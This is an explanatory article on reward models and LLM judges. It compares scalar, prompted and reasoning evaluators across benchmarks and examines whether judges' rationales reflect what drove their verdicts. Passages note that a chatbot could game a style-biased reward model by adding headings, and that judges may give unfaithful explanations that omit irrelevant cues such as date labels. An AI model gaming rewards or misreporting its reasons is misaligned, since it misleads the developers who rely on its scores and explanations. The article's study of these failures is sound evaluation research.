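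Chi and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna as the prompted judges, partly for their low cost, so a stronger model might close a gap of 1 or 2 points. But the reward model had to judge newer and more advanced websites than those it was trained on. The information given to the judge mattered more than the training. Gemini scored 65.6% when given only the code and 69.1% when also given a record of an AI agent using each site.

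Chi and colleagues say that a reward model trained on enough data from the same domain can be more accurate than a general judge and cheaper to run. They add that many developers lack the data or computing power to train one.

### What the labels contain

A preference label records a choice but not the reason for it. If annotators tend to choose warmer answers, shorter refusals or stories with a twist, a reward model can learn to favor them even if no one has described the pattern. A prompted judge has only the criteria in its prompt and what it learned in its general training.

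People are not very good at supplying the missing criteria. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people said how much they valued seven qualities in a chatbot's answers and then rated answers from 21 models. Participants gave helpfulness and factual accuracy average importance scores of almost 90 out of 100. These priorities don't help much in choosing between two answers that both seem helpful and accurate.

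The survey did not ask about length, formatting or the language of refusals, yet these features were at least as closely related to the ratings as text measures designed to represent the seven qualities. A person's stated priorities did not predict how much length affected their ratings, but people whose comments specifically asked for shorter answers gave length less weight.

The participants shared many of the preferences reflected in their ratings. Information about the individual improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's preferences together improved them by 1.11 points. A reward model that learns one set of preferences for everyone can therefore capture most of what is predictable in this data. These results are correlational, so they do not prove that length or formatting caused the ratings.

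LitBench shows some of these conventions among Reddit's voters. Fein and colleagues used a small neural network to find features that distinguish winning stories from losing ones, and a language model to describe those features. Winning stories tended to contain more self-reflection, dark humour and jokes about storytelling itself. Sustained first-person narration and long passages of world-building were more common in the losing stories. Few people would think to penalise first-person narration in a grading prompt, and doing so would make little sense for fiction in general.

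These features predicted only 61.2% of the votes, compared with 78% for the trained models, so the list misses much of what those models learned. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) similarly found that, in chatbot data, length, sentiment and politeness each had little influence on their own, and refusals were about as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones. The paper concludes that preferences depend on combinations of features, which are harder to write down than a simple rule.

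Criteria in a prompt can even lead an untrained judge to choose the worse answer. In one of Mahan and colleagues' examples, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer is "Dolphin and shark", and the other names sharks, whales and dolphins. The judge's prompt included depth and level of detail among its criteria, and the untrained judge chose the longer list. After training, the judge took the two-species limit into account and chose the shorter answer.

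Annotators' conventions also vary between datasets. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that votes from a public chatbot arena did not favour polite answers, unlike the labels in two other datasets, and did little to encourage less harmful answers. A model trained on those votes would probably be a poor judge for a service that needs polite, cautious answers.

Training also teaches models unwanted patterns. When Fein and colleagues trained a small scalar model on more than a million story pairs without balancing their lengths, it came to prefer the longer story in most cases. Its accuracy on the balanced test levelled off at 70%, even though it had over 20 times as much training data.

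### Putting the missing criteria in the prompt

If the gap comes from unstated conventions, a prompt that states them should narrow it, but the best untrained judge Fein and colleagues tested reached only 73%. They tried six prompts. Three asked which story would get more votes on Reddit, and two of those listed what voters tend to like, such as originality, emotional impact and clever twists. For each family of models, the researchers kept the prompt that worked best on 500 training pairs. They also tried software that rewrites prompts automatically, but it produced worse ones.

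Those lists were broad, though, and contained nothing about first-person narration or world-building. Fein and colleagues did not test a prompt based on the features they found in the votes.

Criteria drawn from preference data have worked better. They closed about five-sixths of the gap in RewardBench 2 scores between Qwen3-32B and the leading scalar model, if the scores from *Skill-RM* and *CLM-as-a-Judge* are comparable.

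A developer can also extract such criteria automatically. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method that turns preference labels into a short list of written principles, which a language model then applies as a judge. People can read the list and check it for biases. The method avoids training a reward model but still needs preference labels.

Showing the judge a few labelled examples is simpler than training it, but the results have been inconsistent. Huang and colleagues added two to four random examples to the prompts of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both 2023 models. On a test with human labels, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 64.4% to 70.7% but lowered GPT-4's from 75.8% to 64.9%. On another test, GPT-3.5's score fell by 3 points. Newer models may make better use of examples, but a handful can hardly convey as much as tens of thousands of pairs.

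Calibration, which uses labelled examples to correct a judge's scores, helps less here. Suppose a judge rates two stories 6 and 7, and readers prefer the one rated 6. A correction that stretches the scale might change the ratings to 4 and 8, but the story readers like less still scores higher. Calibration can change which story ranks first only if the correction depends on something besides the score, such as an answer's length or its position in the prompt. Correcting for length or position bias may fix some close calls, but it does not train the judge to predict what readers like.

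### New questions, new answers and new domains

The training that makes an evaluator good at one task can make it worse at others. Fein and colleagues tried their best LitBench model on five other sets of writing comparisons, most of them involving edited AI drafts. It scored 66.8% on one and between 47% and 54% on the other four, about the same as guessing.

The scalar model also transferred poorly to new stories written by AI. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the model picked the best and worst for each prompt. Human readers preferred the story it picked as best only 56.4% of the time. This is a weak result for a choice between the top and bottom of 64 stories, though Fein and colleagues treat it as confirmation that the model generalises.

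More training can widen the gap between a judge's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. Mahan and colleagues trained a judge on UltraInteract in three rounds, using explanations that a model generated with the better answer already marked. Over those rounds, the judge's accuracy on familiar data rose from 85.1% to 90.8%, but its RewardBench score fell from 68.6% to 58.2%, a decline that testing only on familiar data would have missed.

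A strong untrained judge can be the better choice on unfamiliar data. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o scored 84.6% on RewardBench with no training for the task, ahead of both ordinary reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B but slightly behind the team's improved generative model, which scored 85.1%. GPT-4o is presumably far larger than these models, so the comparison shows how well the options available to developers perform but doesn't isolate the effect of training.

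Huang and colleagues found similar weaknesses in four early judges with 7 or 13 billion parameters:

- On MT-Bench's two-turn conversations, the trained judges scored between 48.7% and 55.2%, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4.
- Prometheus, which had learned to rate single answers, scored 24.6% on one test when it had to compare two. Rating the answers separately and comparing the ratings raised this to 54.2%.
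- Auto-J scored 58.3% on a test of factual errors when its prompt asked about factuality, and 59.6% with its usual prompt. The new instruction apparently had no useful effect.

Three of the four judges were less accurate than GPT-4 even on their own test sets. GPT-4 had an advantage on one of these three sets because it had produced the labels, but humans labeled the other two. Training on preferences therefore does not always make up for a weak base model.

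Evaluators can also become outdated as the models they judge improve. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* tested this on olympiad-style mathematics problems. It trained three models as judges, with three training methods each, on answers from older models that solved 17–26% of the problems. It then tested the nine judges on answers from newer models that solved 42–50%. All nine were less accurate on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

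Part of that loss may be because stronger models make subtler mistakes. A second comparison controls for this by giving the same new answers to judges trained on old answers and judges trained on new ones. The judges trained on new answers did better in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Developers don't need to start from scratch, though, because further training on new answers brought two of the three old judges to within a point of fully retrained ones and halved the gap for the third.

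New problems caused larger drops in accuracy. The study tested judges on new answers to problems from their training set and on problems they had never seen. Most did worse on the unseen problems, by up to 10.2 points. They had probably learned something about the solutions to particular problems as well as how to check an answer, so a test that reuses training problems will make a judge look better than it is.

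These judges all write text, but scalar reward models have similar trouble. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained scalar output layers on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback. How well the training comparisons connected to the test answers partly explained which models were accurate.

In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where scalar models disagree. They rewrote prompts from six benchmarks, collected answers from 20 language models and had ten reward models score them. For each pair of reward models, they selected the ten pairs of answers on which the scores differed most and asked Claude Sonnet 4 which answer was better.

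This ranking was very different from the one on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, built on Llama 3.1, leads that benchmark but came last here, agreeing with Claude on 24.9% of its disputed pairs. An older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters came first with 91.6%. The test contains only disputed pairs, and the average across the ten models has to be 50%, so a low figure does not mean that a model is usually wrong.

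The method also has weaknesses. Claude is itself a prompted judge, so a reward model that had correctly learned people's unstated preferences could score lower for it. Luo and colleagues rescaled each model's scores using its highest and lowest scores, so a few extreme scores could make a model's other preferences look weak and affect which pairs the researchers selected. The results are a reason to doubt that a high benchmark score carries over to new prompts, but they don't reliably rank the ten models.

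Adapting an evaluator to a new domain may take fewer labels than training it in the first place. Wang and colleagues started from their general reward model and trained it further on 3,000 labelled pairs of summaries. It reached 75.6% accuracy, close to the 77.8% of a model trained on all 92,000 available pairs. The general training made a large difference. In a related test with 5,000 labelled pairs, a model without it scored 56.5%, while one first trained on unlabelled pairs of answers scored 71.6%.

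## How reasoning before the verdict changes the comparison

A model can learn from preference data what people like in an answer, but telling a correct solution from a subtly flawed one also requires working through the solution. Reasoning models can do this before they give a verdict. In tests from September 2026, the strongest reasoning model picked the right answer in 93% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 71% for a recent scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters. On the preference pairs in RewardBench, the scalar model did as well or slightly better.

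### Why working a problem out helps

Suppose a question asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5, and two answers give 47 and 53, both in a confident tone. A judge that reasons can add the 33 multiples of 3 to the 20 multiples of 5, subtract the 6 multiples of 15 counted twice, and get 47. It can then look for the mistake in the other answer. In effect, the judge produces its own reference answer. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade mathematics in 2023, having a reference answer helped it most.

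A scalar reward model scores each answer in one *forward pass*, a single run of the text through the model's layers. The fixed number of layers limits how many steps of computation can build on one another, however hard the question is. A model that writes text runs a new forward pass for every token, so it can write down intermediate results and use them in later steps. A scalar model can still detect a faulty step in an answer that shows its working, or recognise a familiar problem, but it has nowhere to write out the steps needed to work out a result that the answer omits.

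*JEV-as-a-Judge*, a study from Carnegie Mellon University, separates verdicts that a judge can read off the text from those it must derive. JEV is a commercial decision-only judge, so it writes nothing before its verdict. The study compares it with GPT-6 Astra, a reasoning model:

| What the judge has to assess | JEV | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chat quality | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 96.5% | 94.5% |
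| Facts, with the evidence supplied | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Expert knowledge | 83.9% | 90.9% |
| Code | 78.8% | 91.7% |
| Mathematics | 81.8% | 96.2% |
| Logic puzzles | 68.4% | 95.9% |

The same division appears within code. Both judges scored 99–100% on RewardBench's code pairs, in which the bug is visible in the text. On JudgeBench's code pairs, where a judge has to trace what each program does, JEV trailed GPT-6 by 21 points. GPT-6 may also be the stronger model, which is hard to rule out because JEV's size and design are not public. Comparing one model at several reasoning settings avoids that problem, and o3-mini's early JudgeBench score was 10 points higher at its high setting than at its low one.

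Telling an ordinary model to explain itself first does not reliably make its verdicts more accurate. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this with two small models on RewardBench. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 58.8%, and Qwen 2.5 7B's barely changed. Small models seem to need training before their reasoning improves their verdicts.

### Training a judge to reason

Preference pairs contain no reasoning for a model to imitate, but reinforcement learning can train a judge without any. The model writes its reasoning and a verdict, a program checks the verdict against the label, and training makes attempts with correct verdicts more likely.

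*Think-J* begins with a short stage in which the judge learns to imitate reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. To choose the training examples, Huang and colleagues took 10,000 preference pairs, had judge models assess each pair three times, and kept the 1,496 on which at least one verdict was wrong. They then removed near-duplicates and filtered for accuracy, which left 707 pairs. This stage alone raised Llama 3 8B's score on RewardBench from 68.8% to 76.5%.

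The reinforcement learning stage uses an algorithm called GRPO. One example in the paper asks for 9.01, 9.9 and 9.11 in descending order. Response 1 is correct, while Response 2 puts 9.11 first but is written as a full sentence. Training on such a pair could go as follows:

1. The model writes several attempts, say four, each with reasoning and a verdict.
2. A program gives 1 point for a verdict that matches the label and 0 for one that does not, and subtracts 0.5 if the attempt breaks the required format. Suppose the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and −0.5.
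3. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average, 0.375. The two correct attempts are 0.625 above it, and the others are 0.375 and 0.875 below.
4. Training makes the text of the above-average attempts more likely and that of the others less likely, in proportion to these differences. A limit on each update keeps the model from changing too abruptly.

(GRPO normally also divides the differences by the group's standard deviation.)

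If all four attempts earn the same reward, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing about judging from that pair. The most useful pairs are therefore the ones the model judges correctly only some of the time. The reward doesn't depend on the quality of the reasoning, so a correct verdict reached by guessing earns as much as one reached by sound reasoning. A random guess between two answers is right half the time.

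Without the format penalty, the 32-billion-parameter version of Think-J fell from 90.5% to 79.4% on RewardBench. The imitation stage matters less. Llama 3 8B reached 80.8% with reinforcement learning alone and 84.1% with both stages.

Huang and colleagues also trained scalar reward models from the same base models on the same data. They used two sets of human preferences, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Nvidia's HelpSteer2. The overall RewardBench scores were:

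| Base model | Preference data | Scalar reward model | Think-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | HH-RLHF | 79.7% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | HelpSteer2 | 83.9% | 84.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | HH-RLHF | 79.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | HelpSteer2 | 77.3% | 85.3% |

Think-J won all four comparisons, but only the last by a wide margin. The comparisons also slightly favour Think-J, because Huang and colleagues tried two kinds of reinforcement learning and reported the better result.

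With Llama and HelpSteer2, the scalar model beat Think-J by 91.8% to 77.8% on RewardBench's reasoning section, where Think-J might have been expected to do best. The formatting of the answers may explain this. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the correct answers to the section's mathematics problems put the result in a box, while the wrong ones put it after the heading "Answer". A scalar model that happens to favour boxed results can therefore score well without checking any mathematics. The Qwen-based scalar model scored only 61.4% on the same section, perhaps because it had learned a different preference.

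Reasoning also seems to make a judge less sensitive to bad training labels. Huang and colleagues divided HH-RLHF into four groups by estimated quality and trained scalar reward models and the reasoning judge Think-J on each. The scalar models did as well as Think-J or better when trained on the two cleaner groups. On the other two, their accuracy dropped sharply, even below random guessing, while Think-J's stayed fairly stable. The quality estimates came from another reward model, though, so some "bad" labels may be correct ones that this model misjudged.

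### Other reasoning judges and Skywork-Reward-V2

In 2025, several other teams trained judges to reason. DeepSeek-GRM writes a critique and then a score. RM-R1 comes in two versions, one built on an ordinary Qwen model and one on a Qwen model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. J1 is built on Llama. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) compares the published scores of these judges with those of Skywork's second generation of scalar reward models.

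One of the tests they use, RM-Bench, measures whether an evaluator can ignore style. Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer. In the chat section, the wrong answer is a copy of the right one with an error inserted, sometimes in a single word. Both answers come in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with headings, lists and bold text), which gives nine possible pairs. A pair is "easy" if the right answer is the more elaborate one, "hard" if the wrong answer is, and "normal" if the styles match.

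| Evaluator | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B | 88.5% | – | – |
| RM-R1 32B, from ordinary Qwen | 92.9% | 79.1% | – |
| RM-R1 32B, from a reasoning model | 90.9% | 83.9% | – |
| J1 8B | 85.7% | 73.4% | 42.0% |
| J1 70B | 93.3% | 82.7% | 60.0% |
| Think-J 32B | 90.5% | 79.8% | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen 3 8B (scalar) | 93.7% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B (scalar) | 96.4% | 92.8% | 80.0% |

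Starting RM-R1 from a reasoning model raised its score by almost 5 points on RM-Bench but lowered it by 2 on RewardBench and 3 on RMB, whose labels record GPT-4 Turbo's preferences. Prior training in reasoning therefore seems to help more with finding errors than with predicting preferences. DeepSeek-GRM's score on RewardBench rose to 90.4% when a second model helped to combine several of its critiques.

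The JudgeBench scores are not fairly comparable. J1 8B's 42.0% would be worse than guessing if each pair were judged in only one order, so it probably comes from judging each pair in both orders. The Skywork scores give JudgeBench's four categories equal weight, which raises the scores slightly.

Even so, the Llama-based Skywork model leads by a wide margin on RM-Bench, where it beats judges up to nine times its size. Liu and colleagues credit the training data. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and trained on a selection of 26 million, whereas Think-J 32B used fewer than 10,000. But in an earlier experiment, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model.

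The checking involved a good deal of reasoning. Human annotators could consult search engines and language models, and they had a language model run any code. Language models labelled many other pairs, guided by similar examples that people had checked. In a small test of human annotation, the full procedure raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers. So a scalar model can learn from the results of work it could not do itself in one forward pass.

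### Two kinds of reward model trained on the same data

Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference*, published in May 2025, is a set of about 40,000 human comparisons. Specialists judged the answers on science, code and languages other than English. The researchers trained scalar and generative reward models on the same parts of it:

| Training data | RM-Bench, scalar | RM-Bench, generative | JudgeBench, scalar | JudgeBench, generative |
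|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, science and code | 79.9% | 82.8% | 73.7% | 73.4% |
| Multilingual | 82.4% | 84.2% | 69.4% | 72.3% |
| All of it | 78.5% | 82.7% | 68.9% | 75.1% |

The best generative results are 84.2% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, about 2 points and 1 point above the best scalar results. Averaging 32 generated scores for each answer raised the generative results to 85.5% and 78.6%.

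The two models in the first row differ by only one JudgeBench pair out of 350, but the gap between them varies widely by subject. The generative model scored 85.7% on code, compared with 66.7% for the scalar model, while the scalar model led by 3 points on knowledge and 5 on logic puzzles. On RM-Bench, the generative model led by 8 points in mathematics and 5 in code, tied on safety and was slightly behind on chat. Except for the logic puzzles, these results fit the idea that reasoning helps most when a judge has to derive the verdict.

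The scalar and generative models were built on different base models, however. The scalar models used Llama 3.3 70B. That model had failed as a base for a generative model, so the researchers switched to Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super, a 49-billion-parameter reasoning model. Some of the gains in mathematics and code may therefore come from the base model's earlier training. The researchers' conclusion that the method needs a model that already reasons before answering is also too broad, because reinforcement learning worked for Think-J with ordinary Llama and Qwen models, even without the examples from DeepSeek-R1.

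Reasoning did not guarantee resistance to style either. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, the scalar model trained on the multilingual data scored 80.0%, and the generative model trained on the same data scored 75.1%. The scalar model trained on the general, science and code data scored 71.1%, so changing the scalar model's training data made a larger difference than switching from scalar to generative output.

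### The Carnegie Mellon comparison

The judges in these studies are small or date from 2025. *JEV-as-a-Judge* tested much stronger general models in September 2026, alongside a scalar model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. It compared 15 LLM judges and two reward models on 1,500 pairs from RewardBench and all 350 main pairs from JudgeBench. (It also measured fees and tested a system that passes doubtful cases to a stronger judge.)

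The study used single-order scoring, which does not put prompted judges at a disadvantage. The judges returned a verdict and label probabilities without a rationale. Reasoning models could still produce hidden reasoning before the verdict, but most ran at a low reasoning setting.

| Evaluator | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9% | 93.1% |
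| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 87.4% |
| JEV (decision-only) | 92.5% | 78.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 92.8% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.9% | 71.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen 3 8B (scalar) | 94.0% | 71.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 88.9% | 71.1% |
| PairRM (older reward model) | 65.5% | 54.3% |

On JudgeBench, six large commercial reasoning models scored above 87%, and everything else scored below 79%. The scalar model was level with both GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, and GPT-OSS 120B, which is. A little reasoning is therefore not enough by itself, and the strength of the model matters too. The scalar model falls behind on logic puzzles and code. Skywork reports that it scores 67.3% and 73.8% on them, while GPT-6 scored 95.9% and 97.6%.

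GPT-6 was also accurate on JudgeBench pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than GPT-4o. It scored 94.7% on 170 of these pairs, which were harder for the judges of 2024 than the GPT-4o pairs. Both sets have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen some of the questions in training.

RewardBench hardly separates the leading evaluators. The scalar model leads GPT-6 by 1.5 points, or about 22 pairs. When the study compared JEV and GPT-6 on the same pairs, the margin of error was 1.4 points either way, so a lead this small could be mostly chance. The scalar model also came first on 100 RewardBench 2 prompts with four answers each, scoring 79% to GPT-6's 75%. With so few prompts, the true difference could be anywhere from 6 points in GPT-6's favour to 14 in the scalar model's.

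The study also ran GPT-6, JEV and the scalar model on 500 RM-Bench prompts, using all nine pairs of styles and both orders:

| RM-Bench pairs | GPT-6 Astra | JEV | Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: the right answer is more elaborate | 90.3% | 89.4% | 91.9% |
| Normal: the styles match | 91.8% | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| Hard: the wrong answer is more elaborate | 90.1% | 76.6% | 70.6% |

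The content of the answers is meant to be the same in every row, so an evaluator that ignored style would get the same score in all three. GPT-6 nearly does, but the scalar model loses 21 points between the easy and hard pairs, which means that a more elaborate presentation often outweighs an error. A chatbot trained with the scalar model could learn to earn higher rewards by adding headings and detail.

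### How well one scalar model represents the rest

These results rely on a single modern scalar model, which is not Skywork's best. Liu and colleagues report that it scores 73.3% or 73.4% on JudgeBench, about 2 points more than the Carnegie Mellon team found. Most of the difference arises because Liu and colleagues average the four category scores equally, even though JudgeBench has far more knowledge pairs than coding pairs. Counting every pair equally gives 251 correct out of 350, or 71.7%.

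That is still two pairs more than the Carnegie Mellon result. Small numerical differences could explain the two extra pairs, since the Carnegie Mellon team found that running the model on different hardware changed its scores by up to 0.19, enough to reverse a close pair.

Two related models of the same size, both built on Llama 3.1 8B, do considerably better. They score 80.0% and 83.4% on JudgeBench, or 78.6% and 81.7% when every pair counts equally. The second model is experimental. Its training data also included pairs that the selection process had rejected, with their labels reversed. Using this model in the comparison would reduce GPT-6's lead on JudgeBench from 22 points to about 11.

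On RM-Bench's hard pairs, the two models score 86.5% and 93.5%, compared with 70.1% for the Qwen-based model in Skywork's own tests. The experimental model also scores higher than GPT-6 did on the Carnegie Mellon sample (90.1%). Only some scalar models, then, are vulnerable to style. On JudgeBench, however, all of Skywork's scalar models score well below GPT-6.

The Llama-based models warrant caution. Their scores come from their developer, and the standard version came last when Luo and colleagues tested reward models on pairs the models disagreed about. Skywork removed training examples that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt and then checked further for overlap, but such filters can miss reworded questions.

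Other single-pass evaluators have also scored well below GPT-6. *JEV-as-a-Judge* includes results for 21 open decision-only models, most of them with 26 to 31 billion parameters, and the best scored 82.6% on JudgeBench. The study included no scalar reward models larger than 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much more accurate larger ones would be.

### Checking the disputed labels

Wrong labels could create or hide a gap between evaluators. The Carnegie Mellon team therefore had one of its members review every JudgeBench pair on which JEV or GPT-6 disagreed with the benchmark's label, along with similar cases from 400 RewardBench pairs and 240 factual answers. The reviewer did not see the labels or the judges' verdicts. Claude Fable 5.1 then reviewed the same items, and one of the study's authors settled the cases where the two reviews differed.

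JEV and GPT-6 disagreed on 69 JudgeBench pairs. The final human decision favoured GPT-6 on 57 of them and JEV on one, with no clear winner on the other 11. With the corrected labels, GPT-6's accuracy rose slightly, to 93.7%, so labelling errors do not explain the gap between the two judges.

The review did not cover the scalar model's mistakes separately, but label errors can't plausibly explain its low score on JudgeBench. It got about 101 pairs wrong and GPT-6 got only 24 wrong, so GPT-6 agreed with the label on at least 77 of the pairs the scalar model missed. The scalar model's small lead on RewardBench is less secure. Correcting the labels raised GPT-6's score on the 400 reviewed pairs from about 93.5% to 95.2%, and might have raised or lowered the scalar model's score.

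The factual answers came from HaluEval, a collection of correct and invented answers with evidence to check them against. Both judges disagreed with the labels on 26 answers, and the reviewers sided with the judges on 24 of them. Correcting the labels raised GPT-6's accuracy from 86.7% to 98.3% and JEV's from 87.5% to 95.8%, which put GPT-6 ahead.

### When the judge has nothing to check against

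Reasoning helps little if a judge lacks the facts it needs. *JEV-as-a-Judge* tested whether three judges could detect invented claims in general chatbot responses without reference material. On 200 responses, JEV matched the human labels 53.5% of the time, GPT-4.1 mini 54.0% and GPT-5.4, a reasoning model, 56.0%. With a sample this small, none of these results is clearly better than guessing. Yet each judge gave its chosen labels an average probability of between 91% and 96%.

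The same three judges scored 69–70% on summaries when they had the original documents for comparison. The documents may not explain the whole improvement, because the summaries also differ from the chatbot responses in other ways. Some of the labels may also be wrong, since the human review did not cover this test. Neither GPT-6 nor the scalar model was included in this test, so it does not show which kind of evaluator performs better without a reference.

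## What a judge's explanation is worth

A developer can read a prompted judge's explanation to find out why a verdict was wrong, or to check that the judge applied the criteria in its prompt. A model can use the explanation to improve an answer, and having the judge write one may also make the verdict more accurate. Explanations often reveal poor judging that can't be seen from the verdict alone. They are much less reliable as a record of what caused the verdict, because they often omit things that influenced it.

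### Finding mistakes in a judgment

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wants ads for a product called Tips. The ads should suggest playing a game in advance to relieve stress and stay within 100 characters. Answer A never names the product, and its first ad is 119 characters long with the hashtags. Answer B names the product and keeps to the limit, but doesn't mention playing in advance. A human expert preferred B.

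OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o3-mini also chose B. o3's explanation noted that A broke the limit and omitted the name, and acknowledged what B had left out. o3-mini's explanation praised B's emoji, clearly labelled options and heading. The heading described the ads as under 100 characters, but o3-mini did not check their length. We can see only from its explanation, not from its verdict, that o3-mini might have accepted the same heading above ads that were too long.

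When a verdict is wrong, the rationale usually contains a flaw too. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that wrong verdicts almost always came with critiques that did not match a human annotator's. In the MT-Bench example, a reader who checks GPT-4's rationale can see that it added the book prices incorrectly. But a flaw in the rationale may not have caused the wrong verdict.

A judge's explanation also can't show whether it missed an error or noticed it but was swayed by something else. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) investigated this using *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They tested 50 open models on LLMBar's trick questions, where the more attractive answer is the worse one. The models' verdicts matched human labels only 45.6% of the time. A small classifier trained on the same models' activations reached 84.6%, or 68.6% after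 the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features.

The models had therefore computed useful information that their verdicts did not reflect, although this does not prove that they used it in judging. On JudgeBench, the classifier reached 54.8% and the verdicts averaged 54.5% over both orders, so the models may not have detected the errors there.

### Checking that the judge applied the criteria

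A judge can mention a criterion without applying it, as o3-mini did with the character limit. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by planting a known error in one of two answers. When a judge chose the right answer, a separate model checked whether the judge's rationale identified the error or merely restated the verdict. On a hard subset, the rationales passed this check for 83.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts but only 44.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

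Asking for an assessment of each criterion does not guarantee a sounder judgment. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small open models compare summaries, and padded one summary in each pair with redundant text. They used three prompts:

- With an ordinary prompt, the padding moved 4–11% of verdicts towards the longer summary.
- When the judge had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, the shift was 9–14%.
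- When the judge first wrote notes on each criterion, with supporting quotations, and then had to score the summaries from those notes alone, the shift was 0–2%.

The notes also made the judges call ties much more often. They called a tie on 82–94% of pairs of equivalent summaries with no labels, but almost never did so under the ordinary prompt. A tie is the right verdict on such pairs, but a developer who has to pick a winner would gain less from this method. The study gives no margins of error.

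### Using critiques to improve answers

A scalar reward model gives a chatbot's answer only a score, but a judge can also explain what to fix. The JETTS benchmark, presented in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (ICML 2025), tested whether such explanations improve answers. It combined ten judges, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, with eight models that answered problems in mathematics, coding and instruction following. In one task, the answering model revised its answer after reading the judge's critique. The paper concludes that critiques are "currently ineffective in guiding the generator towards better responses".

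A more recent study, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), reports a better result. Revision guided by a judge improved answers to medical and scientific questions. The judges had a list of criteria written for each question, so their feedback could identify specific faults, such as the omission of a required warning. A critique of a mathematical solution, by contrast, helps only if the judge finds the actual mistake, which small judges often fail to do.

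The lists may also make the improvement look larger. The study's external grader scores answers against similar criteria, so a critique may give the writing model information about how its answer will be scored. The two studies therefore don't show how much critiques help when nobody has written down what a good answer should contain.

### Whether explaining makes a judge more accurate

Earlier results conflict on whether a judge is more accurate when it explains before giving a verdict. Explaining first raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 15 points in Mahan and colleagues' test, but lowered Llama 3 8B's by 10 points in Huang and colleagues'. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that removing the explanation made most judges less consistent. On hard comparisons, consistency fell most for weaker models such as Qwen3-30B, while it held steady or rose for the strongest,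 such as DeepSeek-V3. The study measured only consistency, not whether the verdicts were correct.

The order of the critique and verdict matters too. Zhang and colleagues had two judges write a critique before the verdict, after it or not at all. They measured accuracy against the majority vote of three stronger models. Writing the critique after the verdict was the most accurate in five of eight settings.

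A critique written after the verdict cannot have influenced it, so the critique itself did not produce that gain, though asking for one may have changed how the judge approached the task. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then base its verdict on it.

In seven of eight settings, critiques supported their verdicts more often when the model wrote them after the verdict. Agreement between a critique and its verdict is therefore poor evidence that the critique led to the verdict, because a model can also write reasons to fit a decision it has already made.

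Strong reasoning models can judge accurately without writing a rationale. GPT-6 Astra scored 93% on JudgeBench without one, although it could reason before giving its verdict.

### Testing whether a rationale is faithful

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) defines an explanation as *faithful* if it is consistent with the process that produced the decision. A faithful explanation can still contain bad reasons. Suppose a judge picks a story because its label gives a recent date, but writes that the story has vivid characters. This explanation may be correct and convincing, but it is unfaithful because the judge based its verdict on the date.

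Researchers can't read a model's decision process directly, so they test how its verdicts respond to changes. One approach keeps the answers the same and changes something irrelevant, such as a label naming the author. Tapwal and colleagues express the ideal as:

*P*(verdict | answers, label) = *P*(verdict | answers)

If the label changes the probability of a verdict, a rationale that never mentions the label leaves out part of the cause.

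Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran this test on six judges, using 100 pairs of stories from LitBench and 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations written for a Reddit forum. They added invented labels after each pair, for example dating one text to 2025 and the other to 1950. They then swapped the labels and asked the judges again.

In the story results below, the shift is the rate at which the judge chose the first story when that story had the favoured label, minus the rate when the second story had it. If those rates were 60% and 44%, the shift would be 16 percentage points.

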